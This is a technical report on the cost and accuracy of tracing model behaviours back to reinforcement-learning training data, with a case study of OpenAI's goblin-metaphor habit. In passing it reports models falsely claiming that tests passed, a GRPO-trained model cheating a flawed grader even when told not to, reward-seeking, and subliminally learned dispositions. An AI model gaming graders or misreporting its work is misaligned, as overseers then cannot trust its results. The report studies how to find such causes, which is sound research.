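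They also removed the 50 to 300 training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model with five seeds. Removing EOGP's top-ranked examples raised the model's perplexity more than removing those of the other compression methods.

The comparison may be a little unfair to LoRIF. Heo and colleagues wrote their own version of it, which used 256 leading directions for the curvature, while Li and colleagues used at least 2,048 in their main GPT-2 tests. But Li and colleagues also had a larger dataset, so it is hard to say how much the difference in directions matters.

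Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers ranked 1,000 training examples for each of 100 queries and compared the rankings with those of uncompressed EK-FAC. EOGP used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage. Agreement with EK-FAC still improved with more storage, even at the largest storage sizes tested on the 32-billion-parameter model.

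Agreement with EK-FAC is weaker evidence than agreement with retraining, since a store that reproduces EK-FAC's scores exactly also reproduces its mistakes. Heo and colleagues defend substituting EK-FAC for retraining by citing their GPT-2 results, in which the methods that best reproduced EK-FAC's top 20 examples also tended to have the highest LDS. The rank correlation was 0.95 across 28 combinations of method and storage size.

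EOGP takes its curvature from EK-FAC, which could also give it an advantage in the test. To check this, the researchers gave LoGra and GraSS the same curvature correction on the 7-billion-parameter model. EOGP remained well ahead, and the correction generally made the other two worse.

Another weakness is the small number of candidates. Picking the right 20 examples out of 1,000 is weak evidence that a method can find them among millions of rollouts, and TRAK failed when scaled up in this way.

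### How much detail a store needs

The usual mathematical argument for random compression is that it roughly preserves the distances between gradients. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that this doesn't guarantee correct influence scores, because the scores also depend on the inverse of the curvature matrix. They show that the number of values to keep depends on the effective dimension,

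effective dimension = Σ hⱼ / (hⱼ + λ)

where hⱼ is the curvature along direction j and λ is the damping. A direction with curvature far above the damping adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a nearly flat one adds almost nothing. For curvatures of 16 and 1 and a damping of 4, the sum is 16/20 + 1/5 = 1, although there are two directions. Without damping, the store would have to keep at least as many values as there are independent training gradients, which in a large model is roughly the number of training examples.

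The number of bytes needed per rollout depends on how many directions have curvature comparable to the damping or above it, so a larger model or a longer training run does not by itself require more. More damping reduces the number of such directions but also brings the scores closer to plain dot products, which were much less accurate on GPT-2. The required number of values also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

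The GPT-2 measurements of Li and colleagues show how quickly the returns diminish:

| LoRIF store on GPT-2 | Space per example | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 GiB | 0.02 MiB | 0.14 |
| 16.6 GiB | 0.07 MiB | 0.21 |
| 256 GiB | 1.12 MiB | 0.31 |
| 511 GiB | 2.25 MiB | 0.34 |

The first fourfold increase in space raises the LDS by 0.07, and the next thirtyfold increase raises it by another 0.14. The most accurate setting also took six hours to prepare, ten times as long as LoGra's largest store took, because it kept 32 pairs of factors per gradient and 16,384 leading directions.

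These tests cover much milder compression than the runs on large models. The smallest GPT-2 store kept about one byte for every 9,000 in the full gradient, while the large Apertus-70B store kept about one in 360,000. Gradients of the larger model seem to compress better, but nobody has measured an LDS at that scale. The tail-patch scores show only that LoRIF finds more useful examples than LoGra.

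The top-ranked examples may not contain the behavior in question, even when the LDS is high. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern or fact from the training data of small GPT-2-type models and retrained them, to check whether the models had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether three attribution methods, including TrackStar, ranked those sentences highly for the original model. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and how often they did varied with the property, model size and method. If a top-ranked rollout contains no announcement of passing tests, a developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether it taught the habit indirectly or was ranked highly by mistake.

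### Why the index pass hardly gets cheaper

In the Apertus-70B runs, the size of the store varied by a factor of 5.4, but the preparation time varied by only 11 percent. For OLMo3-7B, Li and colleagues built four LoGra stores, and each took about 68 hours to prepare, although the largest was about eight times the size of the smallest. Nearly all of the preparation time goes into running the model forward and backward over the training examples, which every method must do before it can compress a gradient.

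*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the compression itself. It keeps a random selection of each layer's inputs and output gradients, multiplies these, and adds up the products in random groups. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, GraSS compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, and on GPT-2 its LDS was about the same. The whole index pass was about 17 percent faster, at 8,681 tokens per second instead of 7,367. By these figures, compression takes up a little over a quarter of LoGra's pass, so even instant compression would make the pass less than 40 percent faster. GraSS also doesn't shrink the store. When Li and colleagues compared GraSS and LoRIF on GPT-2 with 16.6 GiB stores, GraSS had an LDS of 0.10 and LoRIF 0.21.

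For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Heo and colleagues measured 0.247 seconds per example with EOGP and 0.278 with LoGra on one B200, a newer Nvidia chip. At those speeds, a million examples of about 500 tokens take 69 hours with EOGP and 77 with LoGra, although EOGP's records are a sixteenth of the size. Fitting the PCA directions adds 18.4 minutes. The timings leave out the EK-FAC fit, which would take roughly 30 A100 GPU-hours on 10 million tokens if the time per token that Choe and colleagues measured scales with model size.

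EOGP also has to store the matrices that hold the PCA directions. For this model they take up 481 GB however many examples are stored, as much as the records of about 4.2 million examples. The total for a million examples is therefore about 600 GB, a third of LoGra's 1.8 TB, although the records alone would take up only a sixteenth. Each new batch of queries also has to pass through these matrices. Scoring 100 queries against only 1,000 stored examples took a minute, including the time to load the matrices. A developer with fewer rollouts could keep 256 directions per weight matrix, which reduces the fixed part to 60 GB, or use a variant that replaces PCA with a random projection and doesn't need these matrices.

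Compression can remove little of the dollar cost of the Apertus-70B run. By the 4ND formula, at the speed and price used earlier for the A100, the index pass would take about 1,000 A100 GPU-hours and cost $4,000. At the storage price Choe and colleagues quote, LoGra's store would cost about $42 a month and the small LoRIF store about $8. LoGra's slower queries also matter little, since a developer could run about 600 batches of 1,000 queries in the time the index pass takes. The main benefit of LoRIF and EOGP is better accuracy from the disk space a developer already has.

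To reduce the compute needed for the pass itself, a developer has to process fewer tokens or use a smaller model. A sample may be enough if the aim is to compare environments rather than to find single rollouts. Ten thousand examples from each of a hundred environments would make a sample of one million. At the speed of the Apertus-70B run, indexing that sample at 512 tokens per example would take about 47 hours instead of 180.

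## Running attribution on a 110-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model, using four H200 chips. Their software library, also called dattri-LLM, records each training example's gradient during the backward pass and supplies it to whichever attribution method the developer chooses.

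### Speed and memory at each size

The researchers tested K-FAC, EK-FAC and GradDot, which is the plain dot product of two gradients, on eight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In each run, the library scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each against one query, or four queries for the two largest models. The speeds include the time spent fitting the curvature. The memory figures come from separate runs that processed one sequence at a time, and for the two largest models they are estimated totals across all four chips.

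| Parameters | GradDot, sequences per second | K-FAC | EK-FAC | Memory, GradDot | Memory, K-FAC and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 375 | 337 | 2 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 1.5 billion | 299 | 174 | 174 | 4.8 GB | 6.7 GB |
| 3 billion | 186 | 120 | 116 | 8.7 GB | 12.9 GB |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 33.8 GB | 55.4 GB |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 323 GB | 324 GB |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 476 GB | 476 GB |

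At 7 and 32 billion parameters, EK-FAC processed 84 and 16 sequences per second and needed 29 and 122 GB.

The curvature correction takes a smaller share of the time as the model grows. GradDot was 82 percent faster than EK-FAC on the smallest model but only 23 percent faster on the largest, where running the model takes most of the time. The EK-FAC run on the 110-billion-parameter model took about 91 seconds, or roughly 720 tokens per second per H200. That rate is a starting point for estimating the GPU time needed to run attribution on the data from a whole reinforcement-learning run.

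Of the three other libraries compared, only EleutherAI's Bergson also handled 110 billion parameters, and only with GradDot. LogIX, from Choe and colleagues, only reached 32 billion parameters because it cannot split a model across chips. At that size, dattri-LLM ran EK-FAC 2.3 times as fast as LogIX with the same compression. dattri-LLM's speed advantage over the other two libraries for EK-FAC was much larger, but they used full-size curvature matrices.

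Compression made the largest EK-FAC run possible. Full-size EK-FAC matrices for the feed-forward layers alone would take about 1.4 TB at two bytes per number, and the four chips have 564 GB of memory in total. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore used LoGra's two-sided compression, with 64 numbers per side. The resulting curvature correction is far less detailed than the one Grosse and colleagues used for their 52-billion-parameter model.

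The benchmark shows that the methods can run on a model of this size, but it used only 512 sequences. Li and colleagues indexed about 7,400 times as many examples for the 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, a sequence's compressed gradient takes 4.6 MB, so all 512 would fit in 2.4 GB. A million rollouts would take 4.6 TB, and nobody has built or searched an index of that size for the 110-billion-parameter model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also did not check its scores against retraining.

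### Two ways to keep a gradient

A library can keep a layer's gradient as a full matrix or as the two factors that produce it, the inputs and output gradients at every token position. Both forms contain exactly the same gradient. For a rollout of T tokens and a layer with N_i inputs and N_o outputs, the factors contain T(N_i + N_o) numbers and the matrix N_i·N_o. The factors therefore take less space when

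T < N_i·N_o / (N_i + N_o)

In the 110-billion-parameter model, a feed-forward matrix has 8,192 inputs and 49,152 outputs, so the limit is about 7,000 tokens. The table compares a short rollout with one of 262,144 tokens.

| Rollout | Two factors | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 29 million numbers, 59 MB | 403 million numbers, 805 MB |
| 262,144 tokens | 15 billion numbers, 30 GB | 403 million numbers, 805 MB |

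The limit is lower for smaller layers, at 4,096 tokens for a square attention matrix with 8,192 rows. Compressing both sides to 64 numbers lowers it to 32 tokens. Almost all rollouts are longer than that, so they take less space when stored as a small matrix.

Keeping the factors also means we can still break a score down by token. In one example, the query was the word "shrimp" after "caridean", and the training passage was about a stingray's diet. K-FAC and EK-FAC gave the most weight to the words "of caridean", while GradDot gave the most weight to fragments such as the end of "hunts".

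The form that takes more space is sometimes faster to compute with. To compare two gradients as factors, the program compares every token position in one example with every position in the other, which takes about T²(N_i + N_o) operations. To compare them as matrices, it first builds each matrix, which takes T·N_i·N_o operations, and then each comparison takes only N_i·N_o. For one pair of 512-token sequences and the feed-forward layer above, the factors need 15 billion operations and the matrices 413 billion. But for 100 training sequences and 100 queries of the same length, the matrices need less than a third as many operations, because the program builds each matrix once and uses it in 100 comparisons.

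dattri-LLM estimates both costs for each layer and operation and picks the lower one. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a similar layer-by-layer choice for privacy-preserving training, which has to measure the size of every example's gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested their version on a 410-million-parameter model with sequences of 32 to 2,048 tokens. Always building matrices took 16 to 50 percent longer at lengths up to 512, and always using factors took about 17 percent longer at 2,048. The automatic choice was never more than 2.8 percent slower than the better of the two.

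### What changes with long agent transcripts

Agent rollouts can be more than a hundred times longer than the sequences in the 110-billion-parameter benchmark. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a coding model on rollouts of up to 262,144 tokens. One rollout of that length has as many tokens as all 512 benchmark sequences combined.

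Going from 512 to 262,144 tokens makes a rollout 512 times longer. If the query grows by the same factor, the number of position pairs grows by a factor of 262,144. Comparing a rollout and query of these lengths as factors would take 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations for a single feed-forward layer, about 19 times as many as building the matrices, so a library that always used factors would be a poor choice for long transcripts.

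A short query greatly reduces the number of pairs, which is the rollout's length times the query's length. The sentence reporting that all tests passed has perhaps 20 tokens on its own. But a developer who wants to query the behavior in its natural context has to include the work that came before it. The gradient of the final sentence also reaches those earlier positions through attention, so the query becomes as long as its context.

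Compressing the factors and saving the small matrix is the practical choice for an index of long rollouts, because the extra work then grows linearly with length. Only the model's own attention compute still grows quadratically.

Memory is also a problem. In the 110-billion-parameter GradDot run, each chip processed four sequences at a time, totaling 2,048 tokens, and used 128 of its 141 GB. Mehta and colleagues split long rollouts across chips during training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested dattri-LLM with methods that divide the batch or the parameters but keep each sequence whole, so indexing those long rollouts would require more engineering.

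Some rollouts don't fit into one sequence. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training on rollouts of about 700,000 tokens, in which the agent software summarizes old history and hands work to sub-agents. The training program turns each rollout into several sequences and by default keeps at most five. To score the whole rollout, a developer would have to combine the gradients of these sequences.

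### Checking the scores by replaying training

To measure accuracy, Liu, Zhou and colleagues removed one training sequence from its batch, replayed the run with everything else unchanged, and recorded how the loss changed on other text. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence. It depends on when the sequence appeared in training, whereas an ordinary influence function gives identical sequences the same score regardless of when they appeared.

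The test trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B for 16 steps each on 512 sequences of 128 tokens. The researchers removed 50 sequences one at a time and measured how the loss changed on 64 held-out sequences. They calculated accuracy as the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes across the 50 removed sequences, averaged over the 64 held-out ones. Every replay of a model's training used the same starting parameters and deterministic settings to keep seed noise out of the comparison. But the researchers used only one seed per model, and Sindlinger and colleagues caution that influence functions are sensitive to randomness in training.

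The table gives the accuracy of each method and the time it took to score all 64 queries on one B200.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845, 1,137 s | out of GPU memory | out of GPU memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680, 10 s | 0.526, 51 s | 0.437, 73 s |
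| MAGIC | 0.833, 1,265 s | out of GPU memory | out of GPU memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 846 s | 0.275, 28,026 s | out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699, 15 s | 0.420, 50 s | 0.303, 126 s |
| EK-FAC in Bergson | 0.681, 171 s | 0.432, 4,560 s | out of GPU memory |
| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |

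AdamW-influence did best on all three models. Deng, Hu and colleagues designed it in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) for AdamW, the optimizer that trains most language models. AdamW scales each parameter's update using running averages of past gradients, so removing one example also changes later updates. The method works backward through the recorded training steps to estimate these changes. The two versions that need less computation use ten random selections of gradient entries in each layer and average the resulting scores.

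The test somewhat favors AdamW-influence, because the method estimates exactly what the replay measures. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model, while AdamW-influence also needs the optimizer's averages from every training step, so a developer has to plan for it before training. The times in the table don't include the training run that produces these averages.

MAGIC also follows the whole run, by differentiating through every training step, while SOURCE approximates this by splitting the run into a few segments. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these methods on GPT-2 using the LDS and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. The methods rank in the same order as in the replay test, but the gaps between their scores are very different, so a developer can't compare a replay score with an LDS.

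Compressed EK-FAC, the most sophisticated method in the 110-billion-parameter benchmark, scored 0.699 on GPT-2 but only 0.303 on OLMo-3-7B. EK-FAC with full gradients scored 0.402 on OLMo-3-7B, so compression lowered the score there by about 0.10. Three models from different families are too few to predict compressed EK-FAC's accuracy at 110 billion parameters, but nothing in these results suggests it would improve.

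Replaying training at 110 billion parameters would not take much compute. By the 6ND formula, one original run and 50 replays of this length need about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 4 A100 GPU-hours at the usual speed. Using 32-bit arithmetic, as the tests did to detect very small changes in loss, might raise this to about 65 GPU-hours, or $260. Memory is the harder requirement, because at the 16 bytes per parameter used in the test, the training state would take 1.8 TB, more than three times what four H200s hold.

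A longer run would be a harder test of AdamW-influence. Deng and colleagues found that the method becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises and as more training steps follow the removed example. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its correlation with replayed training fell from 0.665 to 0.276 when the learning rate was 12 times higher. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which often uses low learning rates. Those should help, but Mehta and colleagues' run had 216 updates, compared with 16 in the replay test.

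In that setting, each replay would also have to generate new rollouts, which would add compute and bring back the random variation that the deterministic replays avoided.

dattri-LLM can already record gradients during GRPO training without changes to the training program. Training computes these gradients anyway, so a developer who wants to use AdamW-influence could save them during the run and avoid a separate index pass. EK-FAC and TrackStar would still need that pass, because they compare all gradients at one checkpoint and the recorded ones come from a model that was changing throughout.

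## How OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors from training records

A developer who has kept the rollouts and their rewards can search them for the cause of a behavior before computing any gradients or retraining. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. ChatGPT models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the company traced the habit to a reward meant to give one optional personality a nerdy style.

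### From a word count to a suspect

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI reports no further analysis until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026.

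This time the staff found that the mentions clustered in one personality, a ChatGPT setting that changes the instructions the model reads before a conversation. The instructions for this personality, called Nerdy, were to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

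The instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the goblins but could not easily explain why mentions grew. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881 percent under the Nerdy personality, 737 percent under Quirky and 265 percent under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Unless the Nerdy instructions changed between the two models, something in training must have caused the fortyfold rise. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions.

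### Comparing rewards within a task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how reward signals scored rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they scored rollouts of the same task that contained neither. The signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately.

Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times and mentions goblins in 4 of its answers. A reward for correctness averages 0.6 both for the answers that mention goblins and for those that don't, while a reward for nerdy style averages 0.7 for the answers that mention them and 0.5 for the rest. The difference in average reward, which OpenAI calls uplift, is 0 for correctness and 0.2 for style. Comparing attempts at the same task matters because goblins are relevant to some tasks, such as questions about fantasy games, and those tasks may also have unusually high or low rewards.

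The Nerdy reward had a positive uplift in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, where about 50 percent would be expected for a reward unaffected by the words. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If those 21 datasets were independent, an unaffected reward would have a positive uplift in 16 or more of them about 1.3 percent of the time. Checking many reward signals makes a chance result more likely, but the usage figures had already pointed to Nerdy. The percentage does not show how large the uplift was.

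The comparison also can't show whether the scorer rewarded the word "goblin" or the style around it, because a playful answer is more likely both to mention a goblin and to score well for nerdiness. A developer could test this without any training by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the saved rollouts and scoring them again. The result would affect the fix, because a scorer that gives higher scores to whimsical metaphors in general will also reward other creatures. When OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and then identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

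### What such a search costs

OpenAI gives no cost figures and mentions neither gradients nor retraining branches. Tracing the metaphors required saved rollouts and rewards, a text search, and some work by Codex. The estimates below are for a billion tokens in 250,000 rollouts, with a 100-billion-parameter model reading them. They use the same A100 speed and prices as before.

| Step | Amount | Cost |
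|---|---|---|
| Keeping the text and rewards | about 4 GB | about 9 cents a month |
| Searching the text for a word | about a minute on an ordinary processor | negligible |
| Having the model read 10,000 selected rollouts | 15 A100 GPU-hours | $60 |
| Having the model read all 250,000 rollouts | 370 A100 GPU-hours | $1,500 |
| Index pass on an 8-billion-parameter model, for comparison | 59 A100 GPU-hours | $240 |

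The word search saves most of the money because the model reads only the rollouts it selects. Reading every rollout would cost about six times as much as the index pass on the smaller model. If the traced model were as large as the reader, the index pass would take twice as much compute as reading everything, because reading needs only a forward pass. Codex may not have read many rollouts, since it could have written scripts to count words and average rewards. The employees' time probably cost more than the computing.

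The method worked because the behavior showed up as a word that staff could search for and OpenAI had recorded the Nerdy reward separately. If the logs had contained only total rewards, staff could have found that answers with goblins scored higher, but not which reward was responsible. The word search would not have worked on Nautiyal's logs, which held only hashes of the text.

Developers also need to record where their training examples came from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that training on selected outputs can make the behavior in them a lasting part of the model. It recommends keeping the candidate outputs, the prompt and scorer versions, and the origin of the training data. With these records, a developer who finds "goblin" in a supervised dataset can look up which model wrote the example and which reward favored it.

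### Whether the habit spread from Nerdy

A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only within it. To find out whether the habit had spread, staff tracked the mention rate during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had risen from 1 to 4 percent of answers, mentions without it might have risen from 0.02 to 0.08 percent.

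OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, and described how reusing the model's rollouts could reinforce it. The reward makes creature words more common in rollouts, some rollouts become supervised training data, and the model trained on them uses the words even more often.

This evidence is a correlation. Both rates would also have risen together if another reward in the same run had favored whimsical writing under every prompt. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would have tested the explanation directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

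Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but the drop is weak evidence about training. According to OpenAI's release note, which devicebase reposted, Nerdy users would move to the default personality. If they then saw goblin mentions as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model's parameters.

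In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models that learn to mention goblins under one prompt do so only under that prompt. They used supervised training on answers that all mentioned goblins. They trained some models with no system prompt (the default), some with a persona prompt, and some with the default first and then a persona prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts.

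| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only under a persona prompt, it rarely showed the goblin habit under other prompts. When a model had already learned the habit under the default prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. They also used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as a persona, and without earlier training under the default prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that line than under other prompts.

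These results favor reused rollouts as the main route, at least if the reused examples appeared without the Nerdy prompt. But behavior learned by reinforcement can also spread more directly. When Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with a flawed grader, the model learned to cheat. It cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under the training prompt and in 42 to 55 percent under three other prompts, including 54 percent under a prompt with instructions not to cheat. The training prompt described an expert programmer, which may be closer to the model's usual character than a nerdy mentor is. In their supervised experiments, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt produced internal representations close to the default ones.

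If the habit spread mainly through supervised data, removing the reward would leave its main source in place. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered out training data containing creature words, which covers both possible sources. But if the goblin metaphors disappear from later models, nobody will know which change was responsible.

### Behaviors a word search would miss

A claim that all tests passed is as easy to find as the word "goblin", but it is a fault only when the model has not run the tests. Another model would have to read each rollout to check whether the tests were run. The developer could then compare the rewards for true and false claims within each task. This requires no new method, though it takes more reading than the goblin search.

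Other behaviors leave no such phrase to search for. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to write lists of made-up words or numbers. A judge model that preferred one animal, such as elephants, scored the lists. The rules barred the animals' names from the lists, yet in 17 of 48 setups the trained model's preference shifted measurably toward the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different one. A search for "elephant" would have found nothing, and the reward records would have shown only that some lists scored higher than others.

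The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent, and in several setups the model still named the same animal. However, Kim and Choi report that undesirable dispositions also appeared in the models' answers when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive writing. A gradient search has an advantage here because it doesn't require the rollouts to resemble the behavior.

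A broad motive can be just as hard to search for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests for reward-seeking, the tendency to aim for whatever a grader will score highly. It was clearly present in both checkpoints, but no single readable signal tracked it reliably. Searching the reinforcement-learning records also fails if the cause lies outside them, as Anthropic concluded about blackmail.

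### What the delay cost

GPT-5.4 launched on March 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with computer vision, tool use enhancements* (2026), about four months after the first count in November. GPT-5.2 had come out in between. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced that model on April 23, 49 days after GPT-5.4 launched.

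GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI then added a line to Codex's instructions forbidding the model to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). The line appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

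Adding an instruction takes almost no compute, but it leaves the habit in the model's parameters. Customers who use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API write their own instructions, so the one in Codex does not help them. Instructions may also work only partly. Zhao and colleagues took a small model that accepted no harmful requests and trained it to accept them, after which it accepted every one. With a prompt telling it to refuse, the trained model still accepted 26 percent.

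A reward comparison in November would probably have cost little by the estimates above, and it might have prevented the carryover. We can't be sure, because OpenAI doesn't say when GPT-5.5's training began, and the pattern in the rewards may have been weaker in the GPT-5.1 records. In November, "goblin" was also just one word whose use had risen, and a developer can't investigate every such word by hand. Automatically comparing rewards for all words with unusual growth in use would avoid having to guess which ones will matter.

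A model may also be retired before a slow search finds the cause of its behavior. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists March 11 as the date GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT, six days after GPT-5.4 was released. To keep a habit from carrying over to the next model, a developer has to find its cause before that model's training begins, which can be well before its release. A halving search with seven consecutive retraining runs could easily take too long, even if the developer had enough GPUs.

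## The same costs for 300 billion parameters and four million rollouts

The published cases used different models, chips and amounts of data, so their costs are hard to compare directly. Suppose a developer has trained a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token. The reinforcement learning drew on 100 environments and produced 4 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, which makes 40,000 rollouts per environment and 40 billion tokens in total. No developer has published the cost of tracing a behavior in a run of this size, so the figures below are estimates from the compute formulas and the published measurements.

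The example uses an H200 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated peak. GPU-hours are H200 hours unless another chip is named.

### One index pass and one rerun

| Step | Operations | Operations per second per chip | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index pass | 4ND = 4.8 × 10²² | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 33,000 |
| Policy updates | 6ND = 7.2 × 10²² | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 50,000 |
| Generating the rollouts | 2ND = 2.4 × 10²² | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 67,000 |
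| Full rerun (updates and generation) | 9.6 × 10²² | | 117,000 |

In this estimate, generation runs at a quarter of the speed of the updates because the chip spends much of that time loading parameters instead of computing. Generation therefore takes more GPU time than the updates, although it uses only a third as many operations. A full rerun takes as much GPU time as 3.5 index passes. If generation ran at full speed, a rerun would take as much as 2 index passes.

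The Apertus-70B measurement supports the figure for the index pass. Li and colleagues needed 180 to 200 hours on two H200s to process 3.8 million examples of up to 512 tokens. The model here has 4.3 times as many parameters and its rollouts contain about 21 times as many tokens, so the same work would take 88 times as many GPU-hours, or 32,000 to 35,000. This assumes that all of Li and colleagues' examples were 512 tokens long. If the examples averaged 400 tokens, the estimate rises to 41,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

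The dattri-LLM benchmark gives a similar result. On four H200s, Liu and colleagues scored 6.9 sequences per second on the 110-billion-parameter model with plain dot products, and 5.6 with compressed EK-FAC. Scaled to the example, these speeds give 34,000 GPU-hours for dot products and 42,000 for EK-FAC, including scoring and the curvature fit.

Other software has been slower. The time Heo and colleagues measured for EOGP on a 32-billion-parameter model scales to about 51,000 B200 GPU-hours here, even though the B200 is the faster chip. The software Matlin and colleagues used to build a gradient store for OLMo3-7B took so long per token that it would need over 3 million GPU-hours. The formula therefore estimates the compute needed with good software, and an inefficient program could need a hundred times as much.

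### Testing every environment by retraining

Retraining the model without each of the 100 environments in turn takes 100 reruns, or 11.7 million GPU-hours. This would take nearly eight months on a cluster of 2,048 H200s that did nothing else. Using three seeds takes 300 reruns plus three baselines, or 35 million GPU-hours and about two years on the same cluster.

The cheaper version would probably not identify the cause. If the drops vary as much as in Nautiyal's leave-out test, where the standard deviation was about 0.10, the largest drop among a hundred harmless environments would typically be around 0.2 by chance. That is close to the average drop of 0.27 from the real cause. Averaging over three seeds would reduce the largest chance drop to about 0.1.

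If a single environment is responsible, the halving search with three replicates per round takes 21 reruns, or 2.5 million GPU-hours.

EK-FAC needs much less compute than any of these, but it has to go through the rollouts again for each new batch of queries. By the 6ND formula, one pass takes 50,000 GPU-hours. It may take longer in practice, since Choe and colleagues' EK-FAC pass took three times as long as their index pass, and the same ratio here would give 100,000 GPU-hours. Both figures assume that the developer compresses the query gradients so that a whole batch fits into one pass. The GPU-hours needed to leave out every environment once would be enough for 117 to 233 such batches.

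A developer who stores the projected gradients runs the pass only once. Each new query then needs its own gradient, which takes about 30 seconds of GPU time for a query with 10,000 tokens of context, so 1,000 queries take about 8 GPU-hours. Searching the store adds little, since even the slowest Apertus-70B store took 18 minutes for 1,000 queries.

EK-FAC again takes little compute if the developer narrows down the rollouts first. Bao and colleagues choose candidates by embedding similarity. An embedding model with a billion parameters could read all 40 billion tokens in about 56 GPU-hours. Fitting EK-FAC on 10 million tokens would take about 110 GPU-hours, and computing the gradients of 10,000 candidates would take another 125. The total is about 300 GPU-hours, less than a hundredth of what an index pass takes. However, the shortlist can miss rollouts that don't resemble the behavior.

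### An index pass followed by twelve short branches

A developer can combine the two approaches by using gradients to choose a few suspects and retraining to test them. The plan has four steps:

1. Run one index pass over all the rollouts and add up the scores by environment.
2. Choose the three environments with the highest scores.
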